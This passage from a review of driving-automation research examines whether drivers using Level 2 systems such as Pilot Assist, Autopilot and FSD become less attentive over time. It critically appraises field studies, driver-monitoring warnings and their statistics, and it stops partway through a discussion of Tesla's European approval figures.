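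Misplaced trust is a less convincing explanation here than on the Volvo track. Lee and colleagues had told participants that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard, and participants faced a new event every minute, which reminded them of this. Participants may have acted later because their hands and feet were away from the controls.

The instructions may also have discouraged caution. Participants were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, and any braking or steering switched it off. A manual driver can easily slow a little for a pedestrian who might step out, but a supervising driver has to decide whether that precaution is worth a take-over, and many apparently waited until the danger was certain. Supervising drivers were also less likely than manual drivers to react at all to pedestrians who ended up stopping at the kerb.

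It is uncertain whether keeping hands on the wheel would remove the delay. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures when they had to hold the wheel. On the Volvo track, nine of the 30 people who had to hold it crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the type of failure matters. A driver holding the wheel can feel the car steer the wrong way and resist it almost by reflex, but cannot feel an obstacle ahead.

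## Field studies in which attention fell over weeks

The drivers on Volvo's test track had only half an hour to learn that their car handled almost everything well, whereas an owner has months and may watch the car less as it keeps working.

### When checking less is a mistake

Strictly, drivers who watch less are complacent only if they watch less than the car's reliability warrants. Some researchers use the word more loosely. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* uses "complacency" to mean the decline in monitoring performance that often accompanies automation, whether or not that decline is reasonable.

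A simple calculation shows how the right amount of checking depends on the failure rate. Suppose each check costs the driver a small amount of effort, c. Failures begin at random, on average λ times a second, and each does harm k for every second it goes unnoticed. A driver who checks every T seconds notices a failure T/2 seconds late on average, so the average cost per second is

c/T + λkT/2

This is lowest when

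T = √(2c / λk)

A car that fails a quarter as often therefore warrants half as many checks. A driver who used to check every two seconds could reasonably check every four, but checking only every ten would be complacent.

In practice, the harm from noticing a hazard late can rise abruptly. A driver may avoid a stopped truck after noticing it one second late but hit it after noticing it three seconds late, so the right amount of checking also depends on how quickly failures become dangerous. The model in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* implies that, in a simulated flight with one automated task among several, the best checking strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to earlier results, they found that people with very reliable automation had monitored inefficiently but improved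 over time, whereas complacent people should have got worse.

Drivers also have little chance to learn how often the car fails. Someone who has driven 2,000 miles without the car missing an obstacle can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about one per 670 miles, so trust based on real experience can still be far too high.

None of the field studies below measured how often the cars failed, so they can show that drivers paid less attention, but not that drivers were complacent in the strict sense. Counting how often drivers used phones or ate is still a sensible place to start because, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

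### Ten drivers in a Volvo

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers but expects drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers came mostly from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They trained each participant for about 90 minutes and then asked them to use the car as they would their own.

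*Rinse and repeat*, a follow-up by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), presents an updated version of the same data, covering motorway driving above 25 mph. The first table shows how much of the time drivers were manipulating a phone or had both hands off the wheel.

| | Phone, weeks 1–2 | Phone, weeks 3–4 | Hands off, weeks 1–2 | Hands off, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
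| Adaptive cruise control | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Pilot Assist | 1.3% | 6.3% | 0.5% | 6.2% |

The second gives the odds of each behaviour relative to manual driving in the same fortnight, with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 1 means no difference.

| | Phone, weeks 1–2 | Phone, weeks 3–4 | Hands off, weeks 1–2 | Hands off, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.43 (0.15–1.22) | 0.65 (0.12–3.62) | 2.35 (1.49–3.68) | 0.30 (0.03–3.19) |
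| Pilot Assist | 2.02 (0.02–168) | 3.35 (1.54–7.28) | 3.78 (1.40–10.2) | 17.4 (3.44–87.9) |

By the third and fourth weeks, drivers using Pilot Assist handled their phones and let go of the wheel significantly more than when they drove manually. Adaptive cruise control had no such effect, which suggests that the automated steering caused the increase.

The change over time is harder to attribute to automation. The odds of handling a phone rose about fourfold in manual driving too, so participants may partly have been getting used to the car or the cameras. With Pilot Assist the odds rose 6.6-fold, but the confidence interval (0.04 to 1,065) is wide enough to include a large fall or a large rise. The evidence is better for driving with both hands off the wheel, the odds of which rose 9.6-fold with Pilot Assist (confidence interval 2.73 to 33.4) and only twofold in manual driving.

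IIHS announced the trial in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), before the paper came out. It later found errors in how analysts had coded the video, and changed its statement that drivers were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel to 17 times as likely. The correction describes this as the change since the beginning of the study, but 17 matches the odds ratio for Pilot Assist against manual driving late in the trial. The change since the beginning was a little over half that.

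These ratios are based on ten participants' usable recordings, which include only 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist in the first fortnight and 1.0 hour in the second. Drivers had their hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that later hour, which is less than four minutes, or about 20 episodes at the average length of 11 seconds. The later phone figure comes from about seven episodes, compared with about two in the first fortnight. One or two participants could have produced either result.

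The follow-up also combines all activities that occupy the eyes or hands, including eating and grooming. With Pilot Assist, these took up 5.7% of the time early in the trial and 18.8% late, but even this rise was not statistically significant. In manual driving, the figures were 12.1% and 16.8%. Participants therefore seem to have spent less time on these activities with Pilot Assist than in manual driving at first, and about as much by the end. Phone handling and letting go of the wheel did not follow this pattern.

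The analysts coded drivers' activities but not where they looked. A driver who lets go of the wheel is misusing Pilot Assist but may still be watching the road closely. Of the changes found in the trial, the change in hands-off driving is therefore the best supported but the least informative about attention.

### Two more groups of drivers

In 2024, Reagan and colleagues added two groups who drove the same two cars later. Group A is the original ten drivers. Group B (ten people) drove after a software update that kept the automated steering on through bends and past exits where it used to switch off. Group C (nine people) drove after a second update, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on activities that occupy the eyes or hands.

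| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

Group B showed the same overall pattern as group A, and this time the increase with Pilot Assist was significant (an odds ratio of 4.37, from 1.20 to 15.8). The behaviour differed, though, as group B hardly ever let go of the wheel and used electronic devices less as time went on. The whole increase came from activities such as eating and grooming, which rose from 1.1% to 24.0% of the time. Group B's late recordings include only 0.6 hours of Pilot Assist, so the 24.0% amounts to under nine minutes, and a few long meals could account for much of it.

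Group C was busy with other things for about a third of the time from the start. In the first fortnight, its odds of doing so were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving (1.10 to 4.58). The difference was smaller and no longer significant in the second fortnight, mainly because group C had also become more distracted in manual driving.

Much of group C's activity was probably just holding a phone. Its members held one for 9% of all their driving time, compared with 1.9% in group A and 0.8% in group B, but they manipulated one for less than 1% of their time with Pilot Assist. Someone holding a phone can still watch the road, though Zhang's meta-analysis suggests they would take over more than a second later than someone not holding one.

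The published version, by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggests that group C was distracted so soon because its members drove so much on the kind of road where Pilot Assist works well. They drove more than twice as many motorway hours as either of the other groups. Earlier experience of automation does not explain the early distraction, since seven of the group's nine members had never driven a car with adaptive cruise control.

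The recorded hours make this more plausible. Group C averaged two hours of Pilot Assist each in the first fortnight, while members of groups A and B averaged just over 15 minutes over the whole month. If drivers adapt with hours of use rather than days, group C may have become distracted within its first few trips, which a comparison between fortnights would miss.

But group C also differed in other ways. Its training emphasised the automation's benefits, while training for groups A and B emphasised the automation's limits. The researchers had recruited its drivers by weekly motorway mileage, and its car steered itself more continuously than group A's. Ian Reagan told The Washington Times (2024) that his team could not say for sure whether the software had caused the differences between the groups.

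The later results may also come from a different mix of drivers. All three groups used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight, and Reagan and colleagues suggest that some members of the original group tried it cautiously and then gave it up. If cautious drivers stop using the system, the remaining recordings come from more relaxed drivers, and average attention falls even if each driver is as attentive as before.

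The statistical model accounts for repeated observations of the same people, so it does not treat every second of video as independent evidence. However, it estimates an average across the group rather than the change within each driver. Such models also tend to understate uncertainty when there are only nine or ten people. The researchers made 91 comparisons, of which four or five would be significant by chance alone, so no single odds ratio is strong evidence.

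Across the three groups, it is fairly clear that some drivers did more secondary tasks when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. It is less certain that they became more distracted over several weeks, because that finding depends on groups A and B and their 5.6 hours of driving with Pilot Assist.

### Dunn's owners and borrowers

Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, drew on far more driving, with over 19,000 hours from two samples. The first was 30people who drove their own cars for about a year and already knew and trusted the automation. The second was 120 people from NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, who each borrowed one of ten cars for four weeks. Most of them had little or no experience with such systems.

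There was too much video to code by hand, so analysts viewed short clips. For the owners, they took 200 ten-second clips with automated speed and steering both on. They matched each to a clip of the same driver at a similar speed and time of day, with both features available but off. For the borrowers, they viewed 1,388 fifteen-second clips with both features on and 1,228 with neither on, but did not match them.

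| | Owners, Level 2 on | Owners, Level 2 off | Borrowers, Level 2 on | Borrowers, no automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with a non-driving task | 58% | 47% | 60% | 69% |
| Average time looking away from the road ahead | 2.02 of 10 s | 1.29 of 10 s | 2.51 of 15 s | 2.70 of 15 s |

The owners' odds of doing a non-driving task were 1.54 times as high with Level 2 on (1.03 to 2.30). For tasks that occupied the eyes or hands, they were 1.81 times as high (1.20 to 2.74).

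The borrowers showed the opposite pattern. Their odds of doing another task while driving were 1.38 times as high in manual driving as in Level 2 (1.16 to 1.64). Most of this difference came from mental tasks, such as talking to a passenger or on a hands-free phone. The odds of doing a task with the eyes or hands did not differ significantly between the two. Perhaps the borrowers were more often alone when they used the automation, for example on the way to work.

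Dunn and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to experience, with owners trusting the automation more than borrowers did. But the groups also differed in manual driving, when owners looked away from the road 13% of the time and borrowers 18%. With Level 2 on, the figures were 20% and 17%. The proportions of clips with a task show a similar pattern, although the borrowers' clips were longer and so more likely to include one. Trust in automation can explain why owners looked away more than borrowers with Level 2 on, but not why they looked away less when driving manually.

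Differences among the owners' cars make the result harder to interpret. Twelve of the 30 were Teslas, which keep themselves centred in the lane. Several of the others only steered back when they drifted over a line, which Dunn and colleagues acknowledge is not Level 2 automation as SAE International defines it. The Tesla drivers showed no particular difference in non-driving tasks between Level 2 on and off, so the increase seems to have come largely from drivers who still had to steer.

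The study had so few Tesla drivers that it could easily have missed an increase among them. With Level 2 on, 9.3% of the Tesla drivers' glances at things unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds, compared with 6.7% for all 30 owners.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, with drivers switching the automation on because they want to answer a message. If so, the automation might not increase the total time drivers spend on their phones, and Dunn and colleagues point out that answering with the automation on would be better than answering while driving manually. The owners' rate of crashes and near-crashes did not differ significantly between driving with some automation on and driving with it available but off, though nearly all of these events were near-crashes.

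### From learning to relying on the system

To explain why owners and borrowers differed, Dunn and colleagues start from an older account by Saad and colleagues of how drivers adapt to new technology. In the learning phase, drivers find out what a system can and cannot do. In the integration phase, they make it part of their everyday driving. Dunn and colleagues divide this into three:

1. In the novelty phase, drivers test the system in real traffic and do not fully trust it.
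2. In the next phase, they have a working idea of what it does and may begin to rely on it too much.
3. Experienced users know the system well and use it often, and may become drowsy or inattentive because they have so little to do.

They assume that the novelty phase lasts at least several weeks. If so, the borrowers never left it, while most of the owners were past it when the recordings began.

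Some evidence supports this. Among all 30 owners, the odds of a task for the eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high with Level 2 on. Excluding the five who had had their cars for less than three months raised this to twice as high, a small change in the predicted direction. In the studies by Naujoks and by Solís-Marcos in Vasta and Biondi's review, only drivers who already knew the systems did more non-driving activities, which also fits.

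If attention falls with experience, the experienced owners should have been drowsier than the borrowers, but analysts saw signs of drowsiness in only 0.6% of the owners' clips, compared with 5.4% of the borrowers' clips with Level 2 on. Differences in when and how far people drove could explain this, but they could equally explain the difference in distraction.

The phases are also inferred from two different groups of drivers, and neither study followed anyone from the first phase to the last. The borrowers had detailed training and an unfamiliar car, while the owners had no training from the researchers. People who buy a car with these features may also trust them more readily from the first day. To show that drivers pass through phases, researchers would have to record the same drivers from their first trip until the system became routine.

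Reagan's trial came closer, because it compared the same groups at two points in time, but its results do not fit the proposed timetable. Groups A and B changed within four weeks, group C was distracted from the start, and Dunn and colleagues saw no sign of adaptation in the borrowers' first month. If the length of each phase can vary this much between drivers, the model is compatible with nearly any result. The borrowers' data could offer a better test, because the researchers sampled clips from every week of the loan, but the published comparison of non-driving tasks pools all four weeks.

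Later projects followed the same drivers for longer. In a study published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), researchers tracked drivers of Level 2 cars for several weeks as they became familiar with the systems. Cooper's commuters did more non-driving tasks as the weeks passed, but the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* reports that this happened both with and without automation. Several weeks may still be too short if the novelty phase lasts that long.

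Experience may also change behaviour for reasons that have little to do with trust. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies*, again found that drivers did non-driving tasks more often, and for more of the time, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off. Drivers new to Level 2 spent longer than experienced ones on tasks involving the centre console or instrument panel. They may just have been looking for the right button, which takes a driver's eyes off the road even if they don't trust the car.

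The cars in Reagan's and Dunn's studies were all from model years 2014 to 2017. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has a project with Virginia Tech to study how drivers behave with newer systems, which steer better and may monitor drivers more effectively. Better steering could lead drivers to look away more, while monitoring could stop them from looking away for long, so the older results may understate or overstate how much drivers look away in newer cars.

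## Field studies in which attention held steady or rose

In other field studies, drivers using partial automation seemed about as attentive as manual drivers, or changed little over weeks of use. Such results can support three different claims:

- Drivers are as attentive with automation on as when they drive manually.
- Drivers' attention with automation on does not fall as they gain experience.
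- Drivers' attention with automation on rises as they gain experience.

Suppose a driver looks away from the road 10% of the time in manual driving and 30% with automation, in both the first week and the tenth. This driver is much less attentive with automation, but has not become less attentive with experience. If the 30% drops to 20%, the driver's attention with automation has risen but is still worse than in manual driving. Another driver might look away 10% of the time in both modes at first and 25% in both two months later. This driver has become much less attentive, but is equally attentive with and without automation.

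Several studies suggest that automation makes little difference to drivers' attention. The evidence on whether attention falls with experience is mixed, and there is hardly any evidence that it rises.

### Automation compared with manual driving

Some on-road experiments with people new to Level 2 found no difference between manual and automated driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites one by McDonnell and colleagues (2021), in which automation had no significant effect on brain activity linked to workload and visual engagement. Weaver and colleagues (2022) asked drivers at intervals whether their minds were wandering. Automation did not significantly change their answers, their heart rate or how well they drove. Lohani's heart measurements are consistent with these results. But the novelty of the technology may have kept all these drivers alert.

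The largest sample comes from the NHTSA study in which 120 people borrowed cars for four weeks. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) summarises the original analysis by Russell and colleagues, who found that drivers did non-driving tasks about 60% of the time whether or not the automation was on. The share of time they looked away from the road and the length of their off-road glances did not differ either. Dunn later analysed the same loans and also found no sign that automation made the drivers more distracted.

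Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019) recorded 17 drivers over ten months. According to Stapel and colleagues, the drivers looked at the centre of the road about 3% less with automation, although their individual glances at the road were longer. They looked at the centre about 4% more when following another vehicle. Vasta and Biondi pooled 17 samples and found a medium-sized shift of gaze away from the road, so the borrowers' results may not be typical.

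Cooper and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They studied 30 commuters who drove on motorways around Salt Lake City and had never used Level 2 automation before. Each week, the researchers randomly chose a control day for each participant to drive without automation. They analysed video from that day and from one ordinary day with similar weather, 297 hours in all, including 124 with automation on. Coders first recorded what the driver was doing while painter's tape on the monitor hid whether the automation was on. The researchers excluded 26 of the 317 control-day recordings because participants had used the automation anyway.

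On ordinary days, participants sometimes chose to drive manually, so there were two kinds of manual driving to compare with automation:

| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with days when drivers had to drive manually | Compared with manual driving by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of fatigue | No significant difference | More |
| Fidgeting | No significant difference | More |
| All non-driving tasks | No significant difference | More |
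| Listening to the radio | More | More |
| Texting | No significant difference | More |
| Phone conversations | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Cooper and colleagues give more weight to the comparison with the control days and conclude that automation did not in itself cause fatigue or a worrying rise in distraction. They suggest that drivers appeared to do worse in the other comparison because they tended to switch the automation on when the road was easy. Even the comparison with the control days should, if anything, have exaggerated the effect of automation, because those days included hard stretches on which drivers might have switched it off.

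Their article is inconsistent about fidgeting. The results section reports more of it with automation than when drivers chose to drive manually, but the discussion reports less. The test statistics match the results section.

The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a real one. The estimated increase in texting over the control days was 1.14 times its standard error, so the data are compatible with no increase or with one nearly three times as large as the estimate. The measure of all tasks counts a minute of using the radio the same as a minute of texting, although the radio takes drivers' eyes off the road only briefly. The coders did not record where drivers were looking, so a driver staring at the mountains would have seemed undistracted. The study supports the claim that automation makes little difference to what drivers do with their hands and phones, but it does not show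 how well they watched the road.

### Functional vigilance on Autopilot

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT examined how Tesla drivers handled difficult moments, to measure what they called functional vigilance. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* quotes their definition, which combines the abilities to detect critical signals and to judge when to drive manually and when to supervise. A driver who glances at a phone on an empty road but takes over before the roadworks could therefore count as functionally vigilant.

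Fridman and colleagues reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. According to Rei's *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of these situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% were classed as "other", and there were no slow responses or missed hazards. The researchers concluded that drivers did not seem to trust Autopilot so much that their functional vigilance suffered significantly.

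The lack of missed hazards is limited evidence that drivers stayed attentive, because the sample started from moments when Autopilot disengaged. A driver who overlooked a hazard would often have left Autopilot on, and unless it then disengaged by itself, the moment would not be in the data. There were also too few miles to rule out rare failures. Drivers covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them (about 112,500 miles) on Autopilot. Even if the researchers had caught every missed hazard, finding none over that distance would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 37,500 miles, at 95% confidence.

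The drivers also had a lot of practice, since on these figures they dealt with a tricky situation about once every 13 miles on Autopilot. Fridman and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have stayed vigilant because they had learned where Autopilot fails, both by encountering its imperfections and by experimenting with it on unsuitable roads. If so, drivers of a car that fails less often might be less vigilant.

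Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, quoted the study on Twitter as evidence of Autopilot's safety, as he had earlier quoted the company's own statistics. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article in The Drive, objects that the researchers recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums. Many members of these forums are enthusiasts and some own Tesla shares, so they may have driven with unusual care for a study that could make Autopilot look good. He also points out that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. Niedermeyer did not give Fridman space to reply in the article. He admits that a quarrel may bias him, since Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but his point about recruitment doesn't depend on Fridman's motives.

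The published percentages show that when drivers took over in difficult situations, they generally did so in good time. This is compatible with Morando's later finding that drivers took more long glances away from the road on Autopilot, since a long glance rarely coincides with a hazard. The percentages pool all the drivers and have no manual driving for comparison. They do not show that drivers were as attentive on Autopilot as without it, or that their attention held steady over time.

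Cooper and colleagues apply the same term to their commuters, who used the automation less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder. This fits the part of the definition about choosing when to supervise, but it does not show that the commuters would have noticed a failure while supervising.

### Changes over six to twelve weeks

Cooper and colleagues followed the same commuters for six to eight weeks, which provides some of the best evidence on the effects of experience. Signs of fatigue did not change significantly over that time, with or without automation, but fidgeting, texting and phone handling all increased. Texting was unusually rare in the first week and fairly stable afterwards, so drivers may have needed a week to stop worrying about the cameras or the borrowed car.

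Phone use and texting did not grow faster with the automation on than with it off. Faster growth would be expected if drivers had come to rely on it too much. For all non-driving tasks together, the article's table gives a p-value of 0.031, which would be significant, but this looks like a misprint. The test statistic printed beside it, 1.18, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3, and the authors treat the result as non-significant. The commuters' attention therefore fell by some measures, but automation does not seem to have been the cause. The evidence from the last weeks is weaker than that from the first, because only 12 of the 30 participants had usable recordings from week eight.

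The cars gave more automation warnings as the weeks went by, which Cooper and colleagues interpret as drivers supervising in a more relaxed way. Among drivers who received any, the rate ranged from about one warning every half hour to nearly two a minute. Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance and silenced them with light pressure on the steering wheel. But 29 of the 30 participants drove cars that warned them for applying too little force to the wheel, so the increase is better evidence of how they used their hands than of where they looked.

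According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the drivers said in regular surveys that they had become more comfortable using the automation without monitoring it closely and did more unrelated activities while it was on. They also said they were less likely to use it where driving was risky. These reports suggest that attention does fall with experience, although drivers may feel more relaxed and still watch almost as closely.

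These changes are also hard to attribute to drivers giving up on the system, which might explain those in Reagan's trial. The Utah commuters used the automation for more than 70% of their motorway driving, and this share did not change significantly from week to week.

Stapel and colleagues report that the NHTSA borrowers reacted equally fast to requests to hold the steering wheel throughout their four weeks, although in the first week a few deliberately ignored the requests to see what the car would do. This is some evidence that their attention held steady, but a driver can respond quickly to such a request without having watched the road beforehand.

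In a longer study, Stapel and colleagues had 20 people in the Netherlands drive manually for a month, then let them use the automation as they wished for up to about 12 weeks. The study included five car models, but the researchers could work out when the automation was on in only two, a Tesla and a BMW, which left ten drivers. One recorded just a week of driving in the second phase, so the analysis of changes over time covers nine.

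Researchers trained a computer program to tell from a driver's head position whether the driver was attending to the road. It was right 69% of the time, which they judged too poor to use. Drivers look at the road so much that a program could be right most of the time by always classifying them as looking at it. Head position also can't reveal a glance down at a phone if the driver moves only their eyes.

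Stapel and colleagues measured how widely drivers moved their heads. With Level 2 on, sideways head movement did not differ significantly from that in the month of manual driving, and it did not change significantly over the 12 weeks. Up-and-down movement was 0.6 degrees larger in weeks seven to nine than in the first three weeks, then returned to its earlier level. They attribute the temporary increase to uncontrolled differences in driving conditions.

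These results are consistent with attention not falling with experience, but the study could easily have missed a fall. Even a change in head movement would have been hard to interpret, because a driver who turns their head less may be concentrating on the road ahead or daydreaming. The drivers were also unusual, since the eight who gave their details were all men, with an average age of 49, who drove at least 30,000 kilometres a year and described themselves as very interested in car technology. Stapel and colleagues say their sample is too small to generalise from.

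### Faster responses after six weeks of practice

The Utah commuters also did a detection response task, in which the signal was a vibration on the forearm, on one test day before their weeks of commuting and one after. In *This Is Your Brain on Autopilot 2.0*, McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) tested whether practice with automation changed how much attention driving took. With a researcher in the car, participants drove on the straight, busy I-15 motorway and on the winding I-80 through the mountains, each with and without automation.

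The table shows the average response times in milliseconds. The two test days were six to eight weeks apart, so the changes reflect weeks of practice and not what happens within a single drive.

| Road and mode | First test day | Second test day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, manual | 431 | 419 | −12 |
| I-15, automation | 476 | 439 | −37 |
| I-80, manual | 435 | 434 | −1 |
| I-80, automation | 483 | 479 | −4 |

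Drivers responded more slowly with automation on both roads and both days. On I-15 their responses became faster in both modes, but by 25 milliseconds more with automation. The improvement in manual driving may just reflect practice with the button, in which case the extra 25 milliseconds would reflect practice with the automation. On I-80 response times hardly changed.

The researchers interpreted the faster responses as a sign that drivers were paying less attention to driving, not that they were more alert. *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same Utah group, explains that the group used the task to measure how much attention drivers invested in driving, on the view that a driver who responds slowly to the vibration is busy with the road. The full report published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic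 Safety therefore concludes that drivers at first paid more attention to driving with automation than without it, and that after six weeks they paid significantly less than before, at least on the simpler road. The summary of the journal article reports only that their workload decreased.

Slow responses can also come from drowsiness. If they did here, the conclusions are reversed, and drivers were less alert with automation than without it but became more alert with practice. The response times could therefore support either the claim that supervising drivers are as attentive as manual drivers or the claim that attention rises with experience, but not both.

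During the same drives, McDonnell and colleagues also recorded alpha brain activity at the back of the head, which increases when people are less visually engaged, and theta activity at the front, which increases with mental effort. Neither differed significantly between automated and manual driving or between the two test days, so the recordings show no sign that attention rose or fell with practice. The alpha result is weak evidence that automation makes little difference, because alpha activity did not differ significantly even between driving and sitting in a parked car while doing the same task. Theta activity did differ between those two situations, so the theta result is somewhat better evidence.

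The change in response times may also be less certain than it looks. The statistical model allowed for some drivers being faster overall, but not for some changing more than others between test days. With thousands of responses per condition, a change can be highly significant in such a model even if only a few of the 30 drivers produced it.

### What drivers learn with experience

The field evidence that attention rises with experience is weak, because it depends on an interpretation of the Utah response times that the researchers themselves reject. The commuters' behaviour, the Dutch drivers' head movements and the borrowers' reactions to requests showed no clear improvement.

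Drivers seem to learn more about the systems as they use them. Stapel and colleagues cite a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which drivers' understanding of adaptive cruise control settled within about three and a half hours of use. In another, by Larsson, users continued to become more aware of the system's limits over ten months. Larsson and others also found that experience can help drivers switch between automation and manual control faster.

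This knowledge could make supervision safer even if drivers watch the road less. Someone who knows that the car struggles with faded lane markings can look up before reaching them. But the drivers in Beggiato's study and the users in Larsson's ten-month comparison had adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver. Knowing where a Level 2 system usually fails may also encourage drivers to look away everywhere else, which would leave them less prepared for a failure they have never encountered.

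Niedermeyer, writing in The Drive, expects functional vigilance to decline over longer periods, which he says would match the experience of Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars. He also quotes Musk, who said that serious accidents on Autopilot almost always involve experienced users and blamed complacency. Even if true, this wouldn't prove that drivers become less careful with experience, because experienced users probably drive most of the Autopilot miles and so would have most of the accidents even if they watched the road as carefully as beginners.

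## Driver monitoring and what its warnings show

Manufacturers and regulators use warnings as evidence of how attentive drivers are, but what a count of warnings shows depends on what the sensors measure. The Utah commuters' warnings, for example, mostly reflected how they held the wheel.

### Sensing hands and eyes

Some driver monitoring systems measure the turning force on the steering wheel. A force sensor registers a hand only when it moves the wheel, so a driver who rests a hand on the wheel while the car steers may seem to have let go. Other systems use a touch sensor in the wheel, which detects even a resting hand. Neither sensor detects whether the driver is looking at the road.

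A camera facing the driver can track the head or the eyes. Eye tracking can catch glances that head tracking misses, but it needs a clear view of the eyes. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, had people code video of drivers around the time of each warning. In about a third of cases, the coders could not tell where the driver was looking, sometimes because it was dark or the driver wore dark sunglasses.

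Even perfect eye tracking measures only where the eyes point. Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A driver can look straight at an obstacle and still hit it, as the crashes on Volvo's test track showed. Some drivers also learn to pass a sensor's checks without paying attention.

### From a flashing icon to a lockout

Most systems start with a mild warning and make it stronger if the driver doesn't respond. A mild warning is less annoying and less likely to startle the driver into swerving or braking hard. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied, the warnings had four stages:

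1. A small icon of hands on a wheel appears on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. There is no sound.
2. The hands in the icon turn red, the light flashes faster and a short tone sounds.
3. Two short tones sound.
4. A large red icon appears, a tone sounds continuously and the car slows down. The driver cannot use the automated steering again for the rest of the drive, which is called a lockout.

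The sequence could skip stages, depending on what the driver was doing and what was happening on the road.

A driver who is looking at a phone may not see a silent first-stage warning. In the 72 cases that went beyond the first stage, that stage lasted 13 seconds on average. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 400 metres in that time.

### Fourteen new Autopilot users

Mueller and colleagues lent these cars for a month to 14 people, 12 of them men, who had never used partial automation. The participants had about 90 minutes of training and then used the cars as their own. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. All but 2% of the warnings ended at the first stage.

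| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Warnings that went further, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage warning | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The published version, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), reports that drivers learned to respond to warnings faster, so fewer warnings escalated. Drivers also spent more time on non-driving activities and looked away from the road more. The researchers conclude that drivers had learned the sequence of warnings and fitted other activities between them. For example, a driver who knows the first warning is mild can write a message until it appears, move the wheel and resume writing. If this account is right, the warnings limited how long drivers were disengaged each time, but not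 how often they disengaged.

Over the month, the number of escalated warnings fell while the total number of warnings rose, so the two counts suggest opposite changes in attention. Neither measures attention directly. In the first week, most warnings went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, presumably because they had not yet learned how firmly to move it.

If the percentages in the last row of the table apply to all first-stage warnings, warnings to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from roughly 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while warnings to drivers with both hands off rose from roughly 50 to 190. The 26% rise in the total therefore understates how much drivers changed the way they held the wheel. But drivers with their hands off the wheel may still have been watching the road.

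The fall in lockouts is weaker evidence of learning. Only four drivers had any, and one of them had 12 of the 16. That driver tried to switch Autopilot back on after three of those lockouts, once within two seconds. A lockout prevents a driver from misusing the automation for the rest of the trip, but it doesn't necessarily make them want to stop misusing it.

The study also had no group that drove without warnings, so it cannot show whether drivers would have been more or less distracted without them. Coders examined only the warnings and the ten seconds before and after each one, and these periods may not be typical of the rest of the drive. They had to count all use of the central screen as related to driving because they could not tell whether someone was checking the speed or choosing music. The cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it for monitoring at the time,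 so the gaps between warnings may be different in cars that track the driver's eyes.

### Tesla's evidence for European approval

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses a camera to monitor the driver. It is still a Level 2 system, although it changes lanes, turns at junctions and drives through roundabouts. Tesla's *Article 39* sets out the company's case for European approval and includes several figures on drivers' attention.

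The largest dataset covers 513 million lane changes made with FSD in North America. The monitoring system issued a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of them, and a request to look at the road before 0.6%. Tesla takes this as evidence of "high driver attentiveness", but 2.5% is still nearly 13 million lane changes.

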